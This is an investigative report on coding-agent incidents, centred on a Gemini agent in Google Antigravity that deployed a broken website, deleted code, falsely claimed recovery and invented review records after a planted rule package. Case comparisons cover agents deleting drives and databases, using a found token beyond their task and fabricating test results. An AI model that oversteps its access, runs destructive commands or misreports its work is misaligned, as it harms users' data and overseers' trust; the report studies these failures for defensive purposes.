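Antigravity also had a terminal sandbox, which limited the files and network connections that a command could use. DeepakNess pointed out in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that the sandbox was off by default when it arrived on macOS.

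### Whether a rule file can override the settings

In general it can't. The application produces the approval prompt, and a rule file only influences what the model tries to do.

One user's failed attempt to stop approval prompts with written instructions supports this. On Google's forum, snrnsirh asked how to approve only certain actions automatically, after writing a skill for automated tests that told the agent to "execute all commands immediately without asking". Antigravity kept asking while the user's command setting was "Request Review". A skill isn't a rule file, but both reach the model as text. Another user reported in *True YOLO Mode* (2026) that rule files with similar instructions hadn't removed the prompts. That is weaker evidence, because the prompts also appeared with Turbo switched on, apparently due to a bug.

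Enola.dev's *Google Antigravity* (2026) says that Antigravity keeps its permissions in the user's home folder and that a project can't include its own. It calls this a deliberate protection against untrusted projects granting themselves permissions. The page is a weak source on its own, because a Gemini model wrote it and it describes the product three months after the incident, but it agrees with what snrnsirh found.

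The important exception is any setting that leaves the decision to the agent.

| Command setting | What determines whether the agent pauses | What a "never ask" rule could change |
|---|---|---|
| Off, or Request Review | The user's setting and allow list | Nothing |
| Auto | The agent's judgement | Possibly a lot |
| Turbo | The user's deny list | Nothing, since the agent already doesn't ask |

The criticism of Google is most convincing for the Auto setting, under which the user leaves the agent to judge which commands are risky. A rule file can influence that judgment, without overriding the setting, by stating that the agent need not ask before running any command. A user could reasonably take Auto for a safety check, but a third party's text might persuade the agent to skip it. Nobody appears to have tested how easily such text swayed 3.5 Flash under this setting.

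Workflow files could waive approval more directly. According to another Agentpedia guide, the line `// turbo` above a step lets that step's command run without approval, and `// turbo-all` does the same for the whole file. These files sit inside the project, so Google did let project text waive approval this way, although the user normally had to start the workflow. Antigravity-ide, the npm package that partly matches the developer's account, advertised a workflow named `/deploy`, but nobody has reported that the workflow contained either line or that the developer ran it.

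Users can also approve more commands than they intend. On Mac and Linux, an entry on the allow list matches any command that begins with the same words. Someone who adds `firebase` to avoid having to approve each harmless test command has also approved `firebase deploy`.

Nobody has published the portal developer's settings. If Antigravity had been set to ask before every command, it should have asked before the agent uploaded code or published the new routing. The developer says the agent acted without approval, so the simplest explanation is a permissive setting. The developer could also have had a broad allow list, or clicked through the prompts. The planted rules could have made a large difference to the approvals or none, depending on which of these happened.

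### The update of 19 May 2026

Google launched Antigravity 2.0 on 19 May, the day before the incident (Mehta, 2026, *Google launches Antigravity 2.0 with an updated desktop app and CLI tool*). The new application was built around conversations with agents and had no code editor. The old editor continued as a separate program called Antigravity IDE.

Existing users received the new application automatically. Google DeepMind's *Introducing Google Antigravity 2.0* says the update would ask them whether to keep the editor, which it recommended for developers. But Gergely clicked "Restart to update" and ended up with two applications, neither of which was an editor. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that others had lost their terminals and source control in the middle of projects. In *What's the difference of Antigravity 2.0 and Antigravity IDE*, one user said they had deleted every Antigravity program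 and planned to start again.

Google responded within days. PiunikaWeb reports that Varun Mohan, a Google employee, said the company had never meant to drop the editor and should have been clearer. Google also added a button to open or install the editor.

This confusion could have led someone to the npm package antigravity-ide. A developer whose editor vanished on 19 May might have read a forum reply telling them to install Antigravity IDE, and many programmers would type that name into npm out of habit. The method wouldn't have looked suspicious, because Google's tutorial, *Getting Started with Google Antigravity*, includes a Cloud Run add-on that runs through `npx`. The developer would soon have noticed that no editor had opened, but by then the rule files could already have been in the project.

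No source found so far shows that this happened. The AI Incident Database dates the outage to the following day, which would have left little time, and the developer may have installed the package weeks or months earlier. Critics can still fairly fault Google for giving its editor a name already in use on npm and then making thousands of people look for it, whether or not the portal's developer was one of them.

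According to PiunikaWeb, after the update the separate editor looked for its data in a new folder on Windows, so it opened without the user's old configuration. If that configuration included permission settings, a developer who had chosen strict ones could have lost them without noticing. Google later added a tool that copied old settings across. No one has reported that lost settings contributed to the portal incident.

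### The D: drive

In November 2025, Antigravity erased the D: drive of Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who knew only a little programming. Tassos was building a program to sort photographs into folders by rating, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). The agent's command to clear the cache targeted the whole drive instead of the project folder.

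The command bypassed the Recycle Bin. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the command included an option that suppresses confirmation prompts, and recovery software couldn't restore the files. Tassos had a backup of most of them.

Antigravity didn't ask first because it was in Turbo mode. Tassos accepted part of the blame but argued that Google was also at fault for building a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". Google told The Register that it was investigating but didn't comment on whether tools of this kind had a wider problem.

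Tassos's complaint differs from the one about rule files. Nobody had planted instructions in the project, and the user had switched off approval, so the principle about project text wouldn't have helped. A short list of commands that always require confirmation, such as deleting a whole drive, would have been a better safeguard. By the time of the portal incident, Google had known about this kind of failure for six months.

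A fixed list would have been less useful at the portal, because developers publish new versions of websites every day, whereas users almost never want to delete a drive.

### The case for leaving the choice to users

Google's defenders can point out that the company didn't force anyone to give up approving the agent's actions. It recommended the review-driven mode to new users, and its documentation describes the option to always run commands as "high autonomy, high risk", according to Agentpedia. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* criticises the early product for encouraging settings with little oversight, but acknowledges that Google warned users during setup.

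Many users also wanted fewer prompts. The user who asked for a "true YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once") had already tried six ways to remove them. In *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect*, another user examined the application's code to find out why the prompts kept appearing. Professional programmers often work on disposable copies where mistakes do no harm, and they would soon switch to a competitor if a tool overrode their choices.

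This is a good defence of Turbo, whose label describes what the user is getting, but it is weaker for Auto. A warning about autonomy prepares users for mistakes by Google's model, but does little to prepare them for a package author influencing when that model requests their approval. Users can't knowingly accept that risk if they don't know the rule file exists.

The update introduced hooks, which are settings that let developers intercept and control what the agent does. A suitable hook might have stopped the deployment, but a developer would have had to set it up within about a day of the launch.

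### What Google has changed since

Google has revised the permissions several times since May, though no source links any of the changes to the portal incident.

- **22 June:** Version 2.1.1 added stricter checks. A reply to Erick_Joseph, in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, says that in strict mode the agent must now get confirmation before it opens certain sensitive folders.
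- **22 September:** A renamed plan setting let users review every plan, only those the agent thinks worth reviewing, or none.
- **12 October:** Google put a permissions menu beside the message box, as Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records.
- **28 October:** Antigravity's marketplace for add-ons began to show a notice about third-party tools.

Users now choose between four presets. Agentpedia describes them as follows:

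| Preset | Terminal commands |
|---|---|
| Request Review | Always ask |
| Default | Run inside the sandbox; ask before leaving it |
| Auto (Preview) | Run inside the sandbox; an automatic check decides about the rest |
| Turbo | Run without restriction |

A deny rule blocks an action under every preset. With the Default preset, a planted "never ask" rule should no longer let the agent publish a website unnoticed. `firebase deploy` needs the internet, and the sandbox has no network access unless the user allows it. Antigravity would therefore have to request the user's permission, which a tired developer might still grant.

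The new Auto is also an improvement in principle, because a separate agent reviews commands that need to leave the sandbox. It isn't clear whether that agent also reads the project's rule files, and if it does, the old weakness may remain. Agentpedia advises treating the check as "a filter, not a guarantee".

Turbo still allows the kind of command that erased the D: drive, unless the user has written a deny rule against it. All four presets also let the agent edit files inside the project without asking, so it could still delete 28,745 lines or rewrite its own rule files.

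## Whether the false reports were deception

Permission settings limit what an agent does, but they don't ensure that its reports are true. The agent's false reports are a large part of why the portal story became famous. Bondarev's headline states that Gemini lied, which implies that the agent was trying to mislead someone. An agent can also write false things without trying to mislead anyone, and the reasons for the false recovery message and the false consultation records may have been different. The developer says a rule required consultation files, but nobody has reported a rule that required the agent to claim it had restored the portal.

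### Three readings

Deception here means producing a false belief in someone in order to gain something, such as an approval or an end to awkward questions. The agent's false statements count as deception if they depend on what they would achieve, even if the agent has no feelings or conscious plan. In that case, the false statements should mostly make the agent look good, continue even when it has just read the truth, and become rarer when it knows that the reader will check.

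An agent can also write a file because one is required, whether or not the event it describes took place. If that explains the false records, they should appear almost only where a rule or an automated check requires records. If the check accepts "no review took place", the agent should be willing to write that.

The third possibility is that the agent confabulated, meaning it wrote plausible text without checking whether it was true. If so, its errors should appear where it lacked information, and some should make its conduct look worse than it was. Most should disappear once the agent has the right information.

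These readings can overlap. If a check exists to confirm that a review happened, an agent that passes it with a false file has misled whoever relies on the check. Training can make the readings harder to separate, because a model rewarded for confident reports of success may keep producing them by habit. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may favour working code and answers that sound finished, since honest reporting is harder to measure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that had to predict how a computer would respond to an agent learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its marks from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

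### The recovery message

An honest mistake could easily have produced the recovery message. The agent had apparently started a recovery build, and at some point the portal was working again. If it knew this but had not seen the cancellation or the developer's rollback, it would naturally have inferred that its build had fixed the portal. Failing to check the build's status would still have been careless. A deliberate lie would have been unlikely to fool the developer, who received the message and had just repaired the portal.

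Yang and colleagues describe a very similar case. An agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to the old version, which was still running. The new build hadn't started.

Mistakes of this general kind are common. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 agent reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real programming sessions that developers had agreed to publish. They took one report per session and compared it with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. They counted claims that went further than the evidence as unfaithful, so some of those claims may have been true.

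To find out what agents get wrong, they also studied claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success. Tang and colleagues collected a much larger set of complaints, of which 22.58% concerned an agent misreporting its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim success after failing. Its main data are 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and a program checks whether the database ends up as it should. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. Across all tasks, the rate varied by model from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and was roughly 40% to 50% for the Gemini models.

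On telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was only 3%. This may be evidence of deception, since a liar would hold back when the listener can check. But it may also be because a customer who can check can tell the agent what they see, which gives the agent less need to make up facts. Advani had only one set of tasks like this, with 15 false claims, and treats the link between checking and false claims as a hypothesis.

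The errors tend to favour the agents. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on building or improving other agents with the logs of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the logs contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Deception would produce this pattern, but so would optimism, because an agent that reports a failure has usually just read an error message. One of the nine reports, by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made the results look worse in one place and better in another. It said two tasks had scored zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and 22, and it left out four results that had got worse.

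A stricter definition turns up fewer cases. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which describes a 504-step experiment with four coding agents, counts an over-claim only when the agent claimed completion and its code passed none of the hidden tests. The author confirmed 13 of the 15 provisional flags and overturned the other two. One of those two, which the author had at first confirmed, was a message that began by stating that the functions were not implemented, which shows that even a careful reader can mistake an honest report for a false one.

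The best guess is that the agent confabulated the recovery message. A log showing that it had read the word "cancelled" before it wrote the message would change this.

### The consultation records

Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the consultation records. An agent can miss that someone has cancelled a build, but any reviews it held would have been in its own session, so it could tell without looking anything up that the three reviews hadn't happened.

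The reported rule explains why the files existed better than it explains why their contents were false. Löw reports that the agent said it was trying to satisfy an automated validation check. Much depends on what that check required, and nobody has published it. If it required only that a file exist, the agent could have passed it honestly and didn't. If it required an approval, the agent had to choose between a false record and a blocked deployment, and the package's other rules pushed it to deploy.

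The post-mortem is harder to explain this way, because no reported rule required one. It may have been part of the same validation, or the agent may have added it because a post-mortem normally follows an incident.

Agents seem to invent actions less often than they overstate success. In the sample of withdrawn claims, only 13 of 339 (3.8%) were wrong about whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. A more common failing, close to what happened here, is misreporting that also breaks one of the developer's instructions, typically by reporting a condition as met when it visibly wasn't. This occurred in 27.56% of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues found.

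Agents seem to invent information more often when they write formal documents. *Beyond fabrication*, a 2026 paper on AI research agents, cites two earlier measurements. In MLR-Bench, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases researchers inspected. Another team found 114 breaches of research integrity and traced most of them to work the agent had never done or to numbers that its own records contradicted. *Beyond fabrication* also warns that nearly all such evidence relies on expert review or a single AI judge, with little claim-by-claim checking.

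*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case that closely resembles the consultation records. An agent running on the model deepseek-v4-pro wrote up an analysis of two historical texts. It said it had catalogued 30 statements in one text and 14 in the other as a "robustness check". Its code contained no such catalogue, only 10 and 11 features that the agent had scored itself. An automated grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

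Research papers often include a robustness check, and review files normally name a decision and the people who made it. A model that has read thousands of such documents can fill in those parts just because the format usually includes them. The grader's full marks are more worrying, because a model trained against such a grader learns that invented checks are rewarded.

The agent probably created the records to satisfy the rule and invented details to make the files look normal. Deception is a more serious possibility here than with the recovery message, because the agent had access to the truth and a false approval could have helped get its changes accepted.

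### The Replit database

The best-known earlier case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a prototype on Replit, a service that writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, which quotes a report by Ars Technica, gives his account.

After a promising start, the agent began producing invented data and false test results when it should have shown error messages. Lemkin wrote that it "kept covering up bugs and issues" and that it had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin then declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

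When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false. *Remediation*, an essay by the engineer Vanlightly on how agents handle their own mistakes, notes that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

The invented data is the better evidence for deception, because a page full of fictional people appears to work, while an error message would prompt questions. But programmers routinely use made-up records while they build a site, and a model asked for a working page may supply them for the same reason. It matters whether the agent labelled them as samples, and by Lemkin's account it presented them as real. The false test results are harder to excuse than the made-up records.

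The claim about the rollback is harder to explain as self-protection, because the agent exaggerated the damage when it told the owner that every copy was gone. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent "appeared to mislead" Lemkin about recovery, which describes the effect accurately but leaves the reason open. Confabulation explains the claim well, since people often write "the data is gone" after someone deletes a database, and the agent doesn't seem to have tried the rollback before ruling it out.

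The same agent may therefore have produced false reports for more than one reason within a few days. A mix of causes is also the most likely explanation for the false reports at the portal.

### Passing tests for files that did not exist

Five days before the portal incident, an Antigravity user posted a long complaint, *Antigravity bug* (2026), on Google's developer forum. The user was running Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model in the same line as 3.5 Flash. After a session of more than three hours, the agent displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then said it had implemented and verified the feature. It supplied test output in which three named tests had passed, and it reported a 100% success rate.

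The user ran six rounds of checks. Neither of the new files existed anywhere on the computer or in the project's history. The existing source files lacked the changes the agent had described, and Git had no trace of them.

No one had anything obvious to gain from the false report, and one command was enough to expose it. Confabulation fits these facts well, but part of the fault may have been Google's. If Antigravity returned a message that it had created the files but then failed to save them, it was reasonable for the agent to report that they existed. That wouldn't by itself explain the test results, because a test file that isn't on the disk can't normally pass. The agent's raw terminal output would show whether the model invented those results or Antigravity returned them, but it wasn't among the eight kinds of evidence the user listed.

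When the user presented the evidence, the agent wrote a detailed confession. It described a "simulated success loop" and said that it had run the tests before the user's click had saved the files to disk. That doesn't explain why the files were still missing after the click. The agent also said that it had made up the test output, and later that it lacked "visibility into why" its commands had appeared to succeed. These two statements conflict, because making up the output would explain why the commands had appeared to succeed.

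The complaint nevertheless relies on this confession. Its list of defects comes from the agent's own diagnosis and is labeled that way. The missing files are well documented, but the explanation comes from the agent that had reported passing tests for them.

### What the portal agent's admission is worth

The developer could check the portal agent's admission that it had made up the files. The agent also gave a reason for making them up, but agents are unreliable at explaining causes.

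A language model does not store a record of why it produced a given sentence. When someone asks, it writes a new answer based on the conversation so far, which includes the accusation, and on any project files it has read. The portal's project contained a rule about consultation files. Any competent model that read the rule and the false records could have suggested that the rule explained the records, even if it had never worked on the portal.

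Agents often present guesses about causes as facts. Of the withdrawn claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 25 gave a cause that the evidence hadn't established. In one session, the user's program played no sound, and the agent blamed one component although none of its tests had isolated it. Those explanations were about programs, which an agent can test, but it has no comparable way to test an explanation of its own behaviour.

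An admission doesn't prove that the original claim was wrong. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected, and in 56 of them, about one in seven, the surviving records weren't enough to establish what had happened. Some of those agents may have backed down from a true claim because the user was annoyed.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, because the accusation hasn't yet influenced it, but it can also mislead. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false claims of success, tended to argue in its reasoning that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. If a log of the portal agent's reasoning survives, it would be worth reading for signs that the agent had seen the cancelled build. A log containing only a confident story wouldn't settle whether the false reports were deception.

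An agent's confession can also contain invented claims. In August 2026, a Gemini user complained in *This month the simulation and hallucination has gotten so bad* that agents had passed off simulated results as real, despite a written rule against it. When asked how much of its report was simulated, the agent answered about 95%. The user then gave the clean-up to another Gemini agent, which also invented progress and later blamed a "happy path" bias in a post-mortem. The 95% figure may be right, but it came from the agent whose figures were in doubt. The rule in this case prohibited invention, so a demand for paperwork can't be the only cause of false reports.

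The emotional language in some confessions doesn't help show whether the false reports were deception. Replit's agent said it had been "panicking" when its queries came back empty, which is how a person might explain the same mistake. A confession like this is compatible with all three readings. An agent that had been deceiving the developer would also have a reason to offer an innocent explanation once the developer had found the files.

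### An experiment that would separate the readings

Researchers could test the readings by repeating the task in a copy of a small project with no real visitors. In each run, they would give the agent the same security fix and plant the same routing fault. When the agent started a recovery build, a script would cancel it and restore the site another way. They would then ask the agent for a status report and collect every file it had written.

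They would vary two things independently, which gives four versions of the task. Half of the runs would include the rule that requires consultation files. In half of the runs, the agent would see the build's true status and a note of the rollback before it reported, and in the other half it would see neither.

| Reading | Consultation records without the rule | Recovery claims when the agent has seen the true status |
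|---|---|---|
| Deception | Continue where an approval would help | Continue |
| Letter of the requirement | Almost none | No prediction, since no rule requires the claim |
| Confabulation | Fewer, with some invented reviews in other documents | Almost none |

With 100 runs of each version, a large effect would be easy to see. Suppose the agent falsely claimed the recovery in 40% of the runs where it couldn't see the status and 10% of those where it could. The 30-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points. But if only 2% of runs contained false claims, each version would yield about two, and the researchers would need thousands of runs to detect an effect.

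Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. In some runs, the agent would have to run a command to see the build's status, which would show how often it checks. In others, the researchers would tell the agent that the reader already had the build log, without revealing what the log contained. A drop in false claims in those runs would suggest deception, because the agent would know no more about the build, only that it was more likely to be caught. This would avoid the ambiguity in Advani's telecoms result.

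To study the invented records, the researchers could test the agent with a check that accepts "no review took place" and with one that requires an approval. If the agent wrote honest files for the first and false ones for the second, it would be responding to the requirement, although the false approvals would still mislead anyone who relied on them. If it invented reviews for both, the requirement would be a poor explanation for the false records.

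The same set-up could test the agent's confession. After each false record, the researchers would ask the agent why it had written the file, then show the project and the file to a fresh copy of the model and ask it to guess why. If the two gave the same explanations equally often, whether or not the rule had caused the false records, the agent's account of its reasons would be no more informative than the fresh copy's guess.

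## What similar incidents show about the cause

Other incidents are a crude test of the four views, because each differs from this one in the model, the instructions, the tool or the precautions. If Gemini was the main problem, agents on other models should rarely do this kind of damage. If the rule package was the main problem, the damage should mostly disappear where nobody had installed one. If the set-up was to blame, there should be trouble wherever an agent can reach something valuable. If the cause was a flaw peculiar to Google's product, there should be less trouble with other companies' tools.

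Four well-known cases from July 2025 to September 2026 can be compared with this incident. As with the portal story, the evidence comes mostly from the people who lost data, although the hosting company confirmed the main facts in the PocketOS case.

### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, the product manager who published a session log, asked Gemini CLI to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The command to create the folder apparently failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked.

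According to Gupta's analysis, the moves then overwrote the files one after another, leaving only the last. If someone moves `a.txt` to a folder called `project` that doesn't exist, the computer can rename the file `project` instead. Moving `b.txt` the same way replaces that file, and moving `c.txt` replaces it again. The AI Incident Database records that Gupta also pointed out that the agent never checked whether the folder existed after trying to create it.

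Gupta noticed the problem first, when the new folder didn't appear on the desktop. The agent searched several times before reporting that it had lost the files. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* adds that attempts to undo the moves failed. Google did not answer Mashable's request for comment.

The mistake closely resembles the routing change. This agent sent files to a folder that didn't exist, and ten months later the portal's agent reportedly sent visitors to a service that didn't exist. In both cases, one harmless command would have revealed the error. If these were the only two incidents, they would be decent evidence against Google's models.

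### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. The company lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Crane, the company's founder, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, and was working on a test copy of the service. It found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at the hosting company, Railway. It needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The agent's single request took nine seconds to wipe the live database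 and the backups on the same volume.

The company restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data from its own copies, and Crane announced this on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces the announcement and says that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement.

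Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs and for the backups.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the website didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. PocketOS may therefore have had a safer option without knowing it.

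Others blamed PocketOS. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticised the company for keeping the token among its code, a fair criticism. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blamed a decision to give the agent access to the live system. That goes too far, because by Crane's account nobody meant to give the agent that access and it searched for a password on its own.

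PocketOS had also given its agent standing rules against destructive actions, a precaution much like the portal's memory.md. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The one it quoted at most length was about Git commands, so that rule didn't strictly cover deleting a database. But the agent also wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test copy.

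### A home directory, August 2026

Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who uses coding agents heavily, was tired of the files they left in `/tmp`, a folder for temporary data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he asked Claude Fable to write a script that would give each agent its own folder there and delete it afterwards. The script had to keep any files still in use. Fable's first version did this by detecting which agents were running, and Guillemot rejected it as too complicated.

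Fable then started a fresh copy of the model to check the script for dangers. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to less capable models, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would treat `/tmp` and Guillemot's home directory, which held the developer's own files, as places it must never delete, and the test passed.

The cleanup after the test caused the loss. A much simplified version, with invented names, might look like this:

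```
target="$HOME"
check_protected "$target"   # passes
rm -rf "$target"            # meant for the test's leftovers
```

The last line deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The agent had reused a variable (a named value) that still pointed to the home directory. The process left the `/tmp` folder intact but deleted 700 GB of files, including a week's work, before Guillemot stopped it.

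Guillemot's first post, on 26 August, gave a different cause. According to the version in PCWPlus' *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot*, Claude had deliberately run the deletion on the home directory to test a sandbox, and the sandbox had failed. The reused variable is a more specific explanation and probably came from a closer look at the logs, but it implies carelessness by the agent rather than the recklessness implied by the first post.

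PCWPlus says that Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, other software records and session logs. 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика* (2026) says that only some of it was recovered and that Guillemot had no daily backups.

24 Канал also suggests that Fable might have detected the reused variable if Anthropic's software hadn't replaced it with another model. Other developers had already complained that harmless tasks could trigger such a switch, which then lasted for the whole session, according to 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. One developer wrote a hook to pause the session whenever a switch happened. The article includes no reply from Anthropic.

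The switch may well have made things worse, but a stronger model doesn't guarantee safety. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. This was nearly the same mistake, and the model that made it is newer than Opus 4.8.

### Folder links, September 2026

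In this case, a developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing old stock-options data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says most of the work went well, and the trouble began when the agent rebuilt a testing environment.

In *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, Antipov (2026) describes a project with a mirror, a second copy that needed updating. The existing script couldn't update it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

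The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to different ones. To remove a junction safely, a program deletes only the link. The agent's script instead followed each link and deleted what it found there, which was the live project.

The script's log counted 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believed that the other 48,218 were live files. The script took 103 seconds to delete them, at about 540 files a second, which was too fast for anyone to read the names. The deletion also damaged the project's Git folder. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere, and SC Media UK describes the file history as unrecoverable.

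Antipov reports that as soon as the script finished, the agent addressed the developer by name, asked them to stop and read, and said it had broken something. The warning came too late to save the files, but early enough to keep the developer from building on a ruined project or overwriting disk space that recovery software might need.

Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss, and quotes no response from Anthropic. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* says the developer has since deleted the Reddit post, which makes checking harder. Some Reddit users criticised the lack of backups. A sandbox might have helped, but Claude Code's built-in one needs WSL2, a system for running Linux programs, to work on Windows.

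### The five incidents compared

The table relies on reports from affected users or news outlets. "None reported" does not necessarily mean "none", because the portal's developer found the rule files only after looking for a cause, and other users may not have looked.

| Incident | Model | Access | Outside instructions | Truthful report? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal, May 2026 | Gemini 3.5, probably Flash | The code and, apparently, the live site | Rule package | No; false recovery message and invented reviews | Yes for code and service |
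| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The user's files | None reported | Only after the user missed the files | No, apart from one file |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | A test copy, plus a token it found | None reported | Yes, when asked | Yes, after three days |
| Home directory, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, after a switch from Fable | All the user's files | None reported | Unknown; the user noticed the deletion | Partly |
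| Folder links, September 2026 | Claude, version not reported | Mirror and live project | None reported | Yes, at once | Apparently not for much of it |

Similar incidents most weaken the view that Gemini was to blame. Three of the four other cases involved Claude, and Replit's agent, which deleted a live database in 2025, ran in another company's product. These cases rule out the idea that only a Google model would cause this kind of damage. They don't show that Claude is worse than Gemini, because Claude may be used for more of this work.

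A broader criticism of the models fits the incidents better. In each one, a name or path didn't refer to what the agent apparently assumed. Gupta's new folder didn't exist, PocketOS's volume held live data, Guillemot's variable still pointed to the home directory, the junctions led out of the mirror, and the portal's new service name reportedly didn't match any service. The commands were all valid, so the computer carried them out. The D: drive case also fits, since a command meant for a cache was applied to the whole drive.

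Human programmers make this mistake as well. A Slashdot commenter described a well-known version in which a script tries to enter a folder, fails because the folder doesn't exist, and then deletes everything in the folder it is still in. Junctions are also an old hazard. Microsoft (2025) calls them the biggest remaining gap in its defences against attackers who redirect a program to the wrong files, because an ordinary user can create one that leads to any folder. An agent that follows a junction to the wrong files is therefore making a recognised error, although it can affect tens of thousands of files before anyone has finished reading the command.

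The portal's deletions fit this pattern less well. The agents in the August and September cases were trying to delete something disposable and deleted the wrong thing, whereas the portal's agent had no reported reason to delete anything. The PocketOS case is the closest match, because that agent also went well beyond its task.

The count of 28,745 deleted lines may exaggerate the difference. An agent can delete a whole folder with one command, and the pull request would look the same as if it had removed each file separately. The deletions could have come from thousands of small edits or a few bad commands, and it would take the session log to tell which.

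### What happens without a rule package

None of the other four cases involved a reported rule package, so agents can do serious damage without one. That weakens Löw's claim that the model had not failed, but the package may still have contributed to the damage at the portal.

The package is still a good explanation for what set the portal case apart. No agent in the other four cases published a new version of a live website or invented records of reviews, and the reported rules covered both deployment and review files.

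Smaller reports suggest that agents can do similar things without such rules. *Incident Report*, by murphycrews, describes a session with Railway Agent, the hosting company's own assistant. A user's service wouldn't start because it lacked storage credentials, although the user had already set up both storage and its credentials. Instead of checking for these, the assistant created new storage, replaced the working credentials and deployed the result without asking. When the user objected, it admitted the error and asked for the old credentials so it could restore them.

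Of these reports, this one is most like the portal's routing change. In both, an agent replaced a working setting with a wrong one and deployed it without permission. The report also counts against Abdelwahab's assurance that Railway Agent holds destructive operations for the user to review, although Railway may not have classed replacing credentials as destructive.

Gemini users have reported similar behaviour. In *To the Google Gemini Safety & Alignment Team*, a user complains that an agent that was supposed to deal with a camera error on a small computer stopped the computer's audio services and overwrote a working file without a backup. Users in *When I build an app, gemini constantly lies to me* say Gemini claims to have updated or deleted files when it hasn't. Neither post mentions a rule package, but both are short complaints, and the users could have had rule files they didn't know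 about.

The public cases differ in too many ways at once to isolate the package's effect.

### Access, copies and honest reports

These cases lend the most support to the criticism of the developer's set-up. Each agent had access to something its task didn't require, as Amazon's Kiro did when it ran with an engineer's permissions. The PocketOS case also suggests that written warnings aren't enough, since the company had given the agent safety rules and lost its database anyway.

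The PocketOS incident gives less reason to blame the developer personally, though. The company had the agent working on a test copy, as a careful team would, but the agent could still affect the live system through a token whose power nobody there had understood. A developer can be responsible for the access without knowingly taking the risk. The portal's developer may have been in the same position, for example if the agent used a login saved on the computer.

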